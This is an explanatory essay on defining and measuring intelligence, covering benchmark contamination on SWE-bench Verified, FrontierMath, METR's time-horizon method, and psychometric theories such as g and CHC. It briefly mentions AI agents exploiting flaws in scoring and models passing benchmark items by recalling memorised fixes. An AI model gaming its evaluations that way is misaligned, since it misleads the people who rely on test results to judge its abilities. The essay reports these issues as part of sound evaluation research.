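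To test for that ability, we could change the rules so that pawns capture straight ahead. Deep Blue's engineers would have had to rewrite part of the program. AlphaZero's training procedure could start again under the new rules and would probably produce a strong player, but the finished player couldn't retrain itself. The training procedure does the learning, but we test the player it produces. The same distinction applies to language models, because their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed after release.

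### Does adding "new" repair the definition?

One repair is to define intelligence as the ability to analyse, solve and execute *new* problems. This excludes a student who has memorised last year's exam paper. Psychologists have long stressed novelty for similar reasons, and some AI researchers have proposed formal measures of how efficiently a system learns.

Requiring a problem to be new doesn't exclude the calculator, because whether a problem is new depends on how we describe it. Nearly every problem is new if the description is detailed enough, while a broad enough description leaves hardly any new ones. Probably nobody has ever worked out the product of 48,317,206 and 90,614,553, so that problem is new if we describe it by its numbers. If we describe it as "multiply two eight-digit numbers", it is a familiar problem that calculators have always solved. Similarly, most chess positions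 after the first twenty moves are new arrangements of pieces, but they all belong to the familiar problem of playing chess.

We also have to say for whom the problem is new. A bug that a programmer fixed years ago is new to a pupil who has never seen it and old to a model trained on the fix. To separate skill from memory, it may be best to call a problem new to a system if nothing it has stored, and no procedure it already has, yields the answer without further search or learning. This definition handles both the exam paper and the calculator. But applying it requires knowing what the system has stored, so we still need the inspection that Block described. Even the company that trained a large language model may struggle to say what the model has stored.

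### SWE-bench Verified: when the tester's answers are public

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it was before a human programmer dealt with the issue, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI, which assembled the benchmark in 2024, audits it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

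The audit covered the 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, mostly tests that rejected correct work. In one case the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a correct solution that uses a different name will fail.

That percentage amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. Someone who fixed every problem correctly, without having seen the original fixes or guessing any hidden details, might score only about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, close enough to that limit for remembering the original fixes to be a real advantage.

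OpenAI found that models had memorised some of the problems. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected line of code for one problem when GPT-5 had supplied only the problem's identification number.

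The audit shows that a pass on this benchmark can come from recall. It doesn't show how often, because OpenAI gives no rate, and a model that recites a fix after some prompting may not have relied on it when solving the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem didn't, along with the approximate software version that introduced it. An experienced developer might have remembered that too. Knowing a project's history is part of a programmer's skill, and there is no sharp boundary between that and knowing the answer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

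### FrontierMath: when most of the answers are private

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a test that is much harder to pass from memory. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and Tier 4 is the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test, and the hardest can take a specialist several days. A model can reason and run code before submitting a short program that returns the answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

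The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two figures come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Faulty answer keys could have lowered the early scores, but not by enough to explain the rise. Even if the best 2025 model had solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored only about a third on the new set.

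Recall is a reasonable concern here too, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 25% of those it had. Memorised solutions should have produced the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions. There, the model solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had the solution and 42% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant.

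Astra's score makes this explanation even less likely. The score corresponds to 40 correct answers out of the 41 problems now private, so Astra missed at most one of the problems that Epoch withheld. At least 13 of those are still withheld, unless Epoch has since shared more. This strongly suggests that Astra can solve very difficult stated problems whose answers it didn't have. It is less clear whether Astra fully understood them, since a model might find the right number by experiment without being able to prove it.

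Adamczewski and Bloom remove both doubts in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, so there was no solution to remember. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. This low score isn't evidence that its Tier 4 score came from memory, because the open conjectures are probably much harder than the Tier 4 problems.

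Neither mathematics benchmark measures learning. Astra presumably acquired its skill in training, but its score would be the same whether that took a thousand worked examples or a billion. Epoch gives each FrontierMath problem to a model separately, so nothing the model works out on one can help it with the next. A mathematician who spent days on the first problem might well find the second easier. A tester could look for the same effect in a machine by setting a series of related problems, letting the machine keep what it had worked out, and seeing whether it improved.

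## Executing: carrying a solution out

A good plan can still fail when somebody carries it out. The cyclist allowed for this by planning to test her gears after every half turn of the adjuster. Executing such a plan is a loop of acting, checking the result and correcting.

Engineers call this closed-loop control. A toaster on a timer is open-loop, since it heats every slice for two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen. A thermostat is closed-loop, because it switches the heating on or off according to the room's temperature. Open-loop execution works as long as nothing unexpected happens, which becomes less likely as a task gets longer.

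### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which have to go right, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and it never corrects one, its chance of finishing the task is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An agent that is almost perfect on any single step therefore fails the whole task nearly two times in three. Its chance of success is 80% after 22 steps and 50% after 69.

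Making fewer mistakes helps a great deal. At 99.9% reliability per step, the chance of success over 100 steps rises to about 90%. Correcting mistakes can help just as much. If the agent stays at 99% but notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of success is again about 90%. The cyclist can turn the adjuster back, but some mistakes, such as stripping a bolt, can't be undone.

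AI agents, models that use tools and act over many steps, seem to have had this problem. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown since 2019, and the accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes much of this growth to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

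### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers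 look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring.

METR then fits a curve that predicts success from length. For a task of length *t*, the predicted chance is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) derives the 80% horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so a smaller β gives a shallower curve and a wider gap between the two horizons.

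The horizons have grown quickly. The first four rows below come from METR (2026), which re-estimated older models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
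| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent values, so the figures for 2025 are somewhat too high. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every three months from 2024 onwards in the January estimates.

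### What the 80% horizon adds

If failure were equally likely in every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon, just as 22 steps are about 32% of 69. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant risk of failure would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, or about 9% of the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5 on the same tasks, which were an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of about 18%.

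The gap suggests that accumulating errors are only part of the explanation. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails at the same task every time probably lacks a skill or misreads the instructions, rather than slipping occasionally. The time horizon therefore measures analysing, solving and executing together, and a short one could result from a failure in any of the three.

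Measured progress can also depend on the chosen success rate. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original tasks more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes, a small gain for anyone who needed 80% reliability. This difference may be due to noisy measurements, since METR says the long-run trends at the two levels are very similar.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. The 80% figures partly address this, but METR has no 99% horizon. It explains that measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. How much this gap matters depends on the consequences of a failure. An agent that succeeds half the time is useless for running a payroll, but it may satisfy a programmer who can test a piece of code in a minute,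 provided that its failures are random and another attempt may work.

A claim that an AI model can execute tasks is incomplete without the kind of task, its length and the success rate. Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks almost five hours long with a 50% success rate, and tasks about half an hour long with an 80% success rate.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR acknowledges the limits of its measure. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and a program can score them. A two-hour task is one that a new hire with little background could do in two hours, but someone who knew the project might need far less time. METR also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rates at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar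 exponential trends in these fields but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Time horizons also need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AIs on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This matters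 for claims about human level because METR's professionals sometimes failed, and a 50% horizon doesn't show how often a person would succeed at the same tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists further differences between the benchmark's tasks and real work, all of which METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a scarce resource, and seldom attach serious consequences to a mistake. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, since a model that fails at tidy tasks is unlikely to do better at messy ones, and models have become much better at tidy ones. But the differences are serious for a test of executing, because mistakes that can't be repaired make accumulating errors so harmful.

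Time horizons measured on real work are shorter than those extrapolated from benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on internal tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap comes from measuring tasks by how long people take, because a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long. The horizon is much longer at a lower success rate. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Hong (2026), in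 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff found none of them useful. Part of the problem may be that this work is hard to check. An agent can run code to see whether it works, but it has no quick way to see whether a new AI test is any good, and an agent that can't tell good work from bad has no basis for correcting it.

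### Bodies, money and permission

METR gives its agents the tools they need, but outside a test, executing also depends on things that have little to do with intelligence. A physicist with almost total paralysis may know why an experiment failed and how to fix it, but be unable to lift a spanner. A nurse may know which drug a patient needs but have no authority to prescribe it. If executing means producing the result, the three-part definition makes the physicist less intelligent because of a spinal injury and the nurse less intelligent because of a law.

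Ordinary usage distinguishes intelligence from the ability to act. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes Moore, one of several technology figures surveyed about the Singularity, who didn't see how machines would match people's ability to manipulate things with their hands, even if they became "intellectually more capable than humans". If acting were part of intelligence, it would be odd to call a machine intellectually superior when it couldn't act, yet Moore's remark is easy to understand. The page's response is that robotics is making progress too, which may be true, but that affects what machines will be able to use rather than how intelligent they are.

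Money raises the same difficulty. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in many environments. In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, he imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. He could then achieve far more, but he doubts that anyone would say his intelligence had gone up. His repair is to divide what an agent can achieve by the resources it uses:

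intelligence = optimization power / resources used.

"Optimization power" is his term for the ability to bring about what one wants across many environments.

### Does dividing by resources work?

The division handles some cases well. If two mechanics fix the same fault and one uses half the time and parts of the other, the first gets twice the score. The division also penalises the machine that fixes the gears by spending a year trying every possible setting.

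But under this formula, Muehlhauser's intelligence still changes with the gift. Suppose he can solve ten problems he cares about with $10,000, and 10,000 with $10 billion. His score falls from one problem per $1,000 to one per $1 million, so by this measure the gift makes him a thousand times less intelligent. His score falls whenever extra money brings diminishing returns, as it usually does. The physicist still scores zero if her paralysis prevents her from achieving anything, however few resources she uses.

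Comparing agents at the same budget avoids the first problem, but the ranking may depend on the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an example. Volunteers had competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took them about 16 hours of work. METR then gave six AI models the same task, with up to $10,000 each. The best of them were cheaper than people for small improvements and more expensive for larger ones, a reversal that a single ratio would hide. The crossing point was no higher than $3,300.

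METR also had to add up human labour, computing for experiments and the cost of running the AI, so it converted them all to dollars, assuming $150 an hour for labour. Assuming $300 an hour would have made people look about half as efficient, and the models better by comparison, without any change in the abilities of either.

Any sum of unlike resources has this weakness. Suppose one mechanic repairs a bicycle in an hour with $40 of parts, and another takes three hours with $10 of parts. If an hour of labour costs $20, the repairs cost $60 and $70, so the faster mechanic is more efficient. If an hour costs $10, the repairs cost $50 and $40, so the slower mechanic is more efficient. It would be strange if a change in local wages decided which mechanic was more intelligent.

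Efficiency is easier to score when only one resource matters. Researchers who test robots at finding their way use a measure called success weighted by path length, which Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, include in their survey. If the shortest route is ℓ and the robot travels *p*, a successful trip scores

ℓ / max(*p*, ℓ),

and a failed one scores zero. A robot that travels 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away gets 0.5. This works because distance is the only cost and the best possible route is known. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves for much the same reason.

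Muehlhauser admits in *What is Intelligence?* that his definition is still vague. He suggests fixing a standard range of goals and environments, weighted towards those we care about, and adding a penalty for resource use. That would be an improvement, but someone would still have to decide how heavily to penalise using an hour compared with spending a dollar. His proposal therefore doesn't give a single scale of intelligence, though it is a useful reminder to report what resources an agent used.

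### Competence and performance

Another way to handle the physicist's case comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of a language, from her performance, what she actually says when she may be tired or distracted. More broadly, competence is what a system can do and performance is what it does in given conditions, so a pianist keeps her competence even when she has no piano.

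Suppose the physicist has an assistant who does exactly what she tells him and reports what he sees. She asks for a quarter turn of a valve, hears that the pressure has dropped too far, and asks him to turn it back an eighth. He turns the valve, but she checks the result and corrects it. She is therefore competent at executing, and her paralysis limited only her performance.

The assistant mustn't do too much, because if he were an expert who quietly repaired the fault, the experiment would succeed whatever she said. People who test AI face the same difficulty when they choose a harness, since a harness can supply either missing tools or the solution itself. So anyone who claims that a system is competent has to state what help it may have.

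We can observe only performance, so we must infer competence. METR ran the same tasks through two set-ups. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in one and 78 minutes in the other, and its success rate differed by more than chance would explain. On the enlarged set of tasks, however, its horizons were almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes. The set-up seems to have made a modest difference in these tests, but a tester who sees a model fail in one set-up should still try another before concluding that it lacks the ability.

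### Does executing belong in the definition?

The physicist's case might suggest that the definition doesn't need executing. Each surprise in the laboratory is a small new problem that she analyses and solves. If her checking and correcting are just more analysing and solving, then executing adds only hands and tools, which we have already decided not to count.

Executing a solution requires noticing problems unprompted, keeping the original aim in mind and knowing when to abandon the plan, which is different from solving each small problem when someone points it out. METR observed early on that agents often had the skills for each step but still failed at the whole task, which supports treating execution as a separate ability. A test made up of separate questions would not measure this ability, even if it could be called a kind of analysing.

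Executing a plan also tests it. A wedding planner whose timetable collapses once because of a storm was probably unlucky, but if all her timetables collapse because guests arrive late, they are bad timetables, however sensible they look. Some plans can't be finished in advance. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

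The consequences people argue about, such as machines taking over jobs or building better machines, also depend on action. This is a weaker reason for keeping execution in the definition, because people could carry out a machine's plans. Forecasters therefore have to specify who will act and with what resources, even if their definition of intelligence leaves this out.

The three-part definition probably works best if it keeps executing, defined as the skill of carrying out a plan and adjusting it as events unfold, given stated tools and permissions. Tests such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or holding down a job measure this skill together with the tools and permissions available. For example, a robot that fails the coffee test may understand kitchens well and only need better hands.

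## How psychologists define and measure intelligence

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful intelligence test in France in 1905, before psychologists had given much thought to what intelligence was. Psychologists still don't agree on a definition. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the views of 14 leading investigators. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that most of the 14 equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities. Lewis Terman chose abstract thinking, others chose learning or adapting, and a few included perseverance. When Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman collected 24 experts' opinions for a book in 1986, they needed 55 categories and combinations of categories to classify the answers.

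Sternberg and Kaufman report in *Human abilities* that both groups of experts emphasised the ability to learn and to adapt to one's surroundings, and that the 1986 group added metacognition, which means understanding and controlling one's own thinking. The three-part definition leaves out learning, one of the few things that many experts in both groups wanted to include.

Binet's own account is closer to it. According to Urbina and Dillon, he believed that intelligent thought has direction (knowing what to do and how), adaptation (monitoring one's strategy on the way to a goal) and criticism (evaluating and controlling one's behaviour). The cyclist needed direction to diagnose the slack cable and plan the repair, and adaptation and criticism to test each half turn of the adjuster. In 1923, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. This operational definition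 is circular, because it gives no reason to include vocabulary in the test and leave out running.

The best-known claim of a consensus is "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a list of 25 conclusions that *The Wall Street Journal* printed in December 1994. Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist, drafted it in response to critics of *The Bell Curve*, in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray suggested that average IQ differences between racial groups may be partly genetic. Mainstream scientists now consider that suggestion discredited. Gottfredson defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience.

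She invited 131 researchers to sign but did not let them revise the text. Fifty-two signed, 48 refused and 31 did not reply. By her count, 7 of those who refused thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, declined and said that Sternberg and the test theorist Lee Cronbach had too. He counted only ten experts on measurement among the signatories. The signatures therefore don't establish a consensus. But the refusals are weak evidence against the definition, because anyone who objected to the conclusions about heredity and race had to refuse the whole document.

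The association's task force included people from both sides. Thomas Bouchard, who had signed Gottfredson's statement, and Sternberg both co-wrote its report. In *Intelligence*, Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues review test-based theories alongside theories of multiple intelligences and cultural, developmental and biological approaches.

### The general factor

Psychologists agree much more widely that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The British psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, later called *g*, accounts for it.

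Suppose a psychologist gives a large group of people tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation (imagining how a shape looks when turned). Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and rotation at 0.48, and arithmetic and rotation at 0.42. She assumes that each test reflects a general factor to some degree, which she calls the test's loading, plus something specific to that test. If the general factor is all that two tests share, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

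*r*₁₂ = *a*₁ × *a*₂.

Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for rotation reproduce all three correlations. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, so here *g* accounts for 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores.

Three tests can't show that a single factor is the right model, because some set of three loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test makes it possible to check the model. If memory for lists correlates with vocabulary at 0.40, its loading must be 0.5, so it should correlate with arithmetic at 0.35 and with rotation at 0.30. If memory and rotation instead correlate at 0.50, they share something beyond *g*. Spearman had accepted such "group factors" by 1927.

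Researchers often use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. Krakauer (2026) says in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores.

A general factor describes differences among the people who took the tests. It doesn't show how much ability any of them has, because it is calculated from correlations between test scores, and those would stay the same if everyone's scores doubled.

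### Is *g* a cause or a summary?

Some psychologists think *g* reflects something real in the brain. Spearman spoke of mental energy, Arthur Jensen suggested processing speed or neural efficiency, and others point to a network linking the parietal and frontal lobes. Krakauer calls this supposed cause psychological *g* and distinguishes it from psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity that nobody disputes.

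In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different mental tests could correlate without a general ability causing them to. If the mind contains 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will share about 25 of their 50 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A psychologist who analysed a dozen such tests would find a strong general factor. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other grow during childhood. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes further reading easier.

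Psychologists who think *g* is a real cause have some impressive evidence. General factors from independently devised test batteries correlate above 0.95 with one another, and *g* predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. These findings show that *g* is a stable and useful measure, but they don't settle whether it is a cause. Two long batteries would also agree in Thomson's imaginary mind, because both would draw on nearly all the same processes. And *g* could predict well even if it were only a summary, just as a price index predicts what a family will pay for most things without causing any of the prices.

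If *g* were a single cause of all human abilities and engineers could reproduce it in a machine, strengthening it should improve all the machine's abilities at once, including its skill at designing machines. But if *g* only summarises overlaps between human abilities, there is less reason to expect a machine that excels at some of them to have the rest.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges *g* and narrower abilities in three levels. It is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, whose work Kevin McGrew brought together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises McGrew's version as having *g* at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, including reasoning, visual processing and short-term memory, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. An older hierarchy, by Philip Vernon, places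 the specific skill of changing a tyre under mechanical information, then under practical-mechanical ability, and finally under *g*.

Two of the broad abilities have become especially important in discussions of AI. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge a person has built up. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet compares this pair to the distinction in AI research between acquiring new skills and having skill at particular tasks. The student who memorised last year's exam paper relied on stored knowledge in a test meant to require more than that.

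CHC groups analysing and solving together under fluid reasoning, whereas the three-part definition separates them. A Raven's puzzle, for example, requires fluid reasoning both to work out the pattern and to find the missing piece. CHC hardly covers executing. Most test items take a few minutes at most, so a high score is little evidence of whether someone can keep a project going through months of setbacks.

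### Sternberg's three intelligences

Sternberg has long argued that conventional tests measure too little. His 1985 theory distinguishes analytical, creative and practical intelligence. Analytical intelligence, which is roughly what IQ tests measure, is used for comparing and evaluating. Creative intelligence is used for inventing things and coping with novelty, and practical intelligence for dealing with everyday life. Gottfredson has disputed the evidence that practical intelligence is separate from *g*.

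Sternberg's three intelligences are kinds of ability, whereas analysing, solving and executing are stages of dealing with a problem. The two lists sound similar, but a person may use any of Sternberg's abilities at any stage. The cyclist uses analytical intelligence when she compares possible causes, and again when she judges whether the gears have improved. While solving the problem, she might need creative intelligence to see that a coin could replace a missing tool. She might use practical intelligence at the start to realise that a friend at the repair shop will do the job for free.

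Sternberg's theory also includes metacognitive skills, such as recognising that a problem exists, defining it, choosing a strategy and monitoring the results. These skills are closer to the three-part definition than his three intelligences are, so a psychologist who wanted to test the definition on people would do better to start with them.

### An IQ score is a rank

Whatever theory the designers of a test prefer, they usually report the result as an IQ. They first give the test to a large sample that represents the population, normally in separate age groups. If the average raw score in an age group is *m* and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is *s*, a person with a raw score of *x* has an IQ of

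100 + 15 × (*x* − *m*) / *s*.

On a test with an average of 40 correct answers and a standard deviation of 8, someone who gets 48 right has an IQ of 115 and scores higher than about 84% of people. Someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98%.

Test designers set the average IQ at 100, so a score shows how well a person did relative to others, not in absolute terms. During the twentieth century, people in many countries answered more and more questions correctly, a gain of about three IQ points a decade that the philosopher James Flynn drew attention to. Test publishers respond by testing new samples and resetting the average to 100, so an IQ of 100 now represents a better performance than it did in 1950.

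For the same reason, someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The scale also has a practical upper limit. If scores follow the normal curve exactly, the highest-ranking of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. Any higher score describes a rank that no living person is likely to hold. This supports Eden's point that IQ scores lose their meaning for minds far beyond ours.

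IQ gives some meaning to Chalmers's phrase "as intelligent as an average human", provided that we specify the population and the year. A researcher could give a machine the same test and look up how many people scored lower. This would compare the machine with people on those questions, but it is less clear whether it would compare their intelligence.

### What a test measures in a machine

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that psychologists want a test to be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning that it measures what its designers claim. They check both by giving the test to a sample of the people it is for.

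Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this work doesn't apply to language models. They compare giving a machine an IQ test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the arm has no pulse.

They recommend checking for measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way in two groups. The usual model treats the score on question *i* as

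*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ,

where *ξ* is the person's level of the trait, *α*ᵢ is a baseline for the question, *λ*ᵢ is its loading and *ε*ᵢ is noise. If a question works in the same way for people and machines, the same baseline and loading should fit both. Take the task of repeating a list of digits backwards. In people, it strains a limited memory, and people who are good at it tend to reason well too. A language model still has the digits in its input, so the task may tell us nothing about its reasoning.

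The evidence Sühr and colleagues cite is mostly about personality and attitudes. Language models' answers to personality questionnaires don't vary in the same patterns as people's do. A model that always gives the same answer can look like an average person, because some questions are worded in reverse and its answers cancel out. In another study, models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour in related tasks. These results are good reason for caution, but a model is less likely to solve a reasoning puzzle by accident than to get a human-looking score on a questionnaire about itself.

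A partial defence of using human tests on machines is that a human-level claim concerns performance, so solving a puzzle counts whatever trait lies behind the answer. But a person's score matters mainly because it predicts how she will do at other things, and researchers established those predictions by studying people. Inferring from a machine's high score that it would make a good engineer requires evidence from machines.

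### Gignac and Szodorai's definition

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, propose a definition that psychologists and AI researchers could share. They define human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive processes. They define artificial intelligence the same way, but with computational algorithms in place of perceptual-cognitive processes.

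Each part of this definition addresses a problem that the three-part definition leaves open. "Maximal" means a person's best performance counts, so a bad night's sleep doesn't lower their intelligence. "Novel" excludes the calculator's multiplication and the memorised exam paper. "Perceptual-cognitive" excludes physical strength and wealth, so paralysis doesn't reduce the physicist's intelligence, and ten billion dollars doesn't increase Muehlhauser's.

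The definition also has an operational version, in which the goal is a new, standardised task with objectively correct answers. This makes the definition testable, but the operational version can't measure how good a chemist is at finding problems, because her choice of research question has no objectively correct answer.

Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the evidence supported "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence. An achievement test measures what someone has learned from teaching, such as a term of French. A model trained on an enormous amount of text that passes a law exam has shown achievement in this sense, but that doesn't necessarily mean it could master an unfamiliar subject.

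That reading was reasonable at the time but is now out of date in at least some areas. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of private ARC-AGI-3 games and solved most of the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. These results are much harder to explain as achievement alone, although nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely its training material resembled the games and problems.

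### A CHC score for AI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to apply CHC to machines. Its 33 authors include McGrew, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures this by dividing cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each and adding up the points, so a score of 100% means AGI.

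| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

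The authors specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand and use the best tests available. To test memory storage, for example, a user might ask a model about a grocery list from an earlier conversation. The authors leave out physical skills and senses such as touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors".

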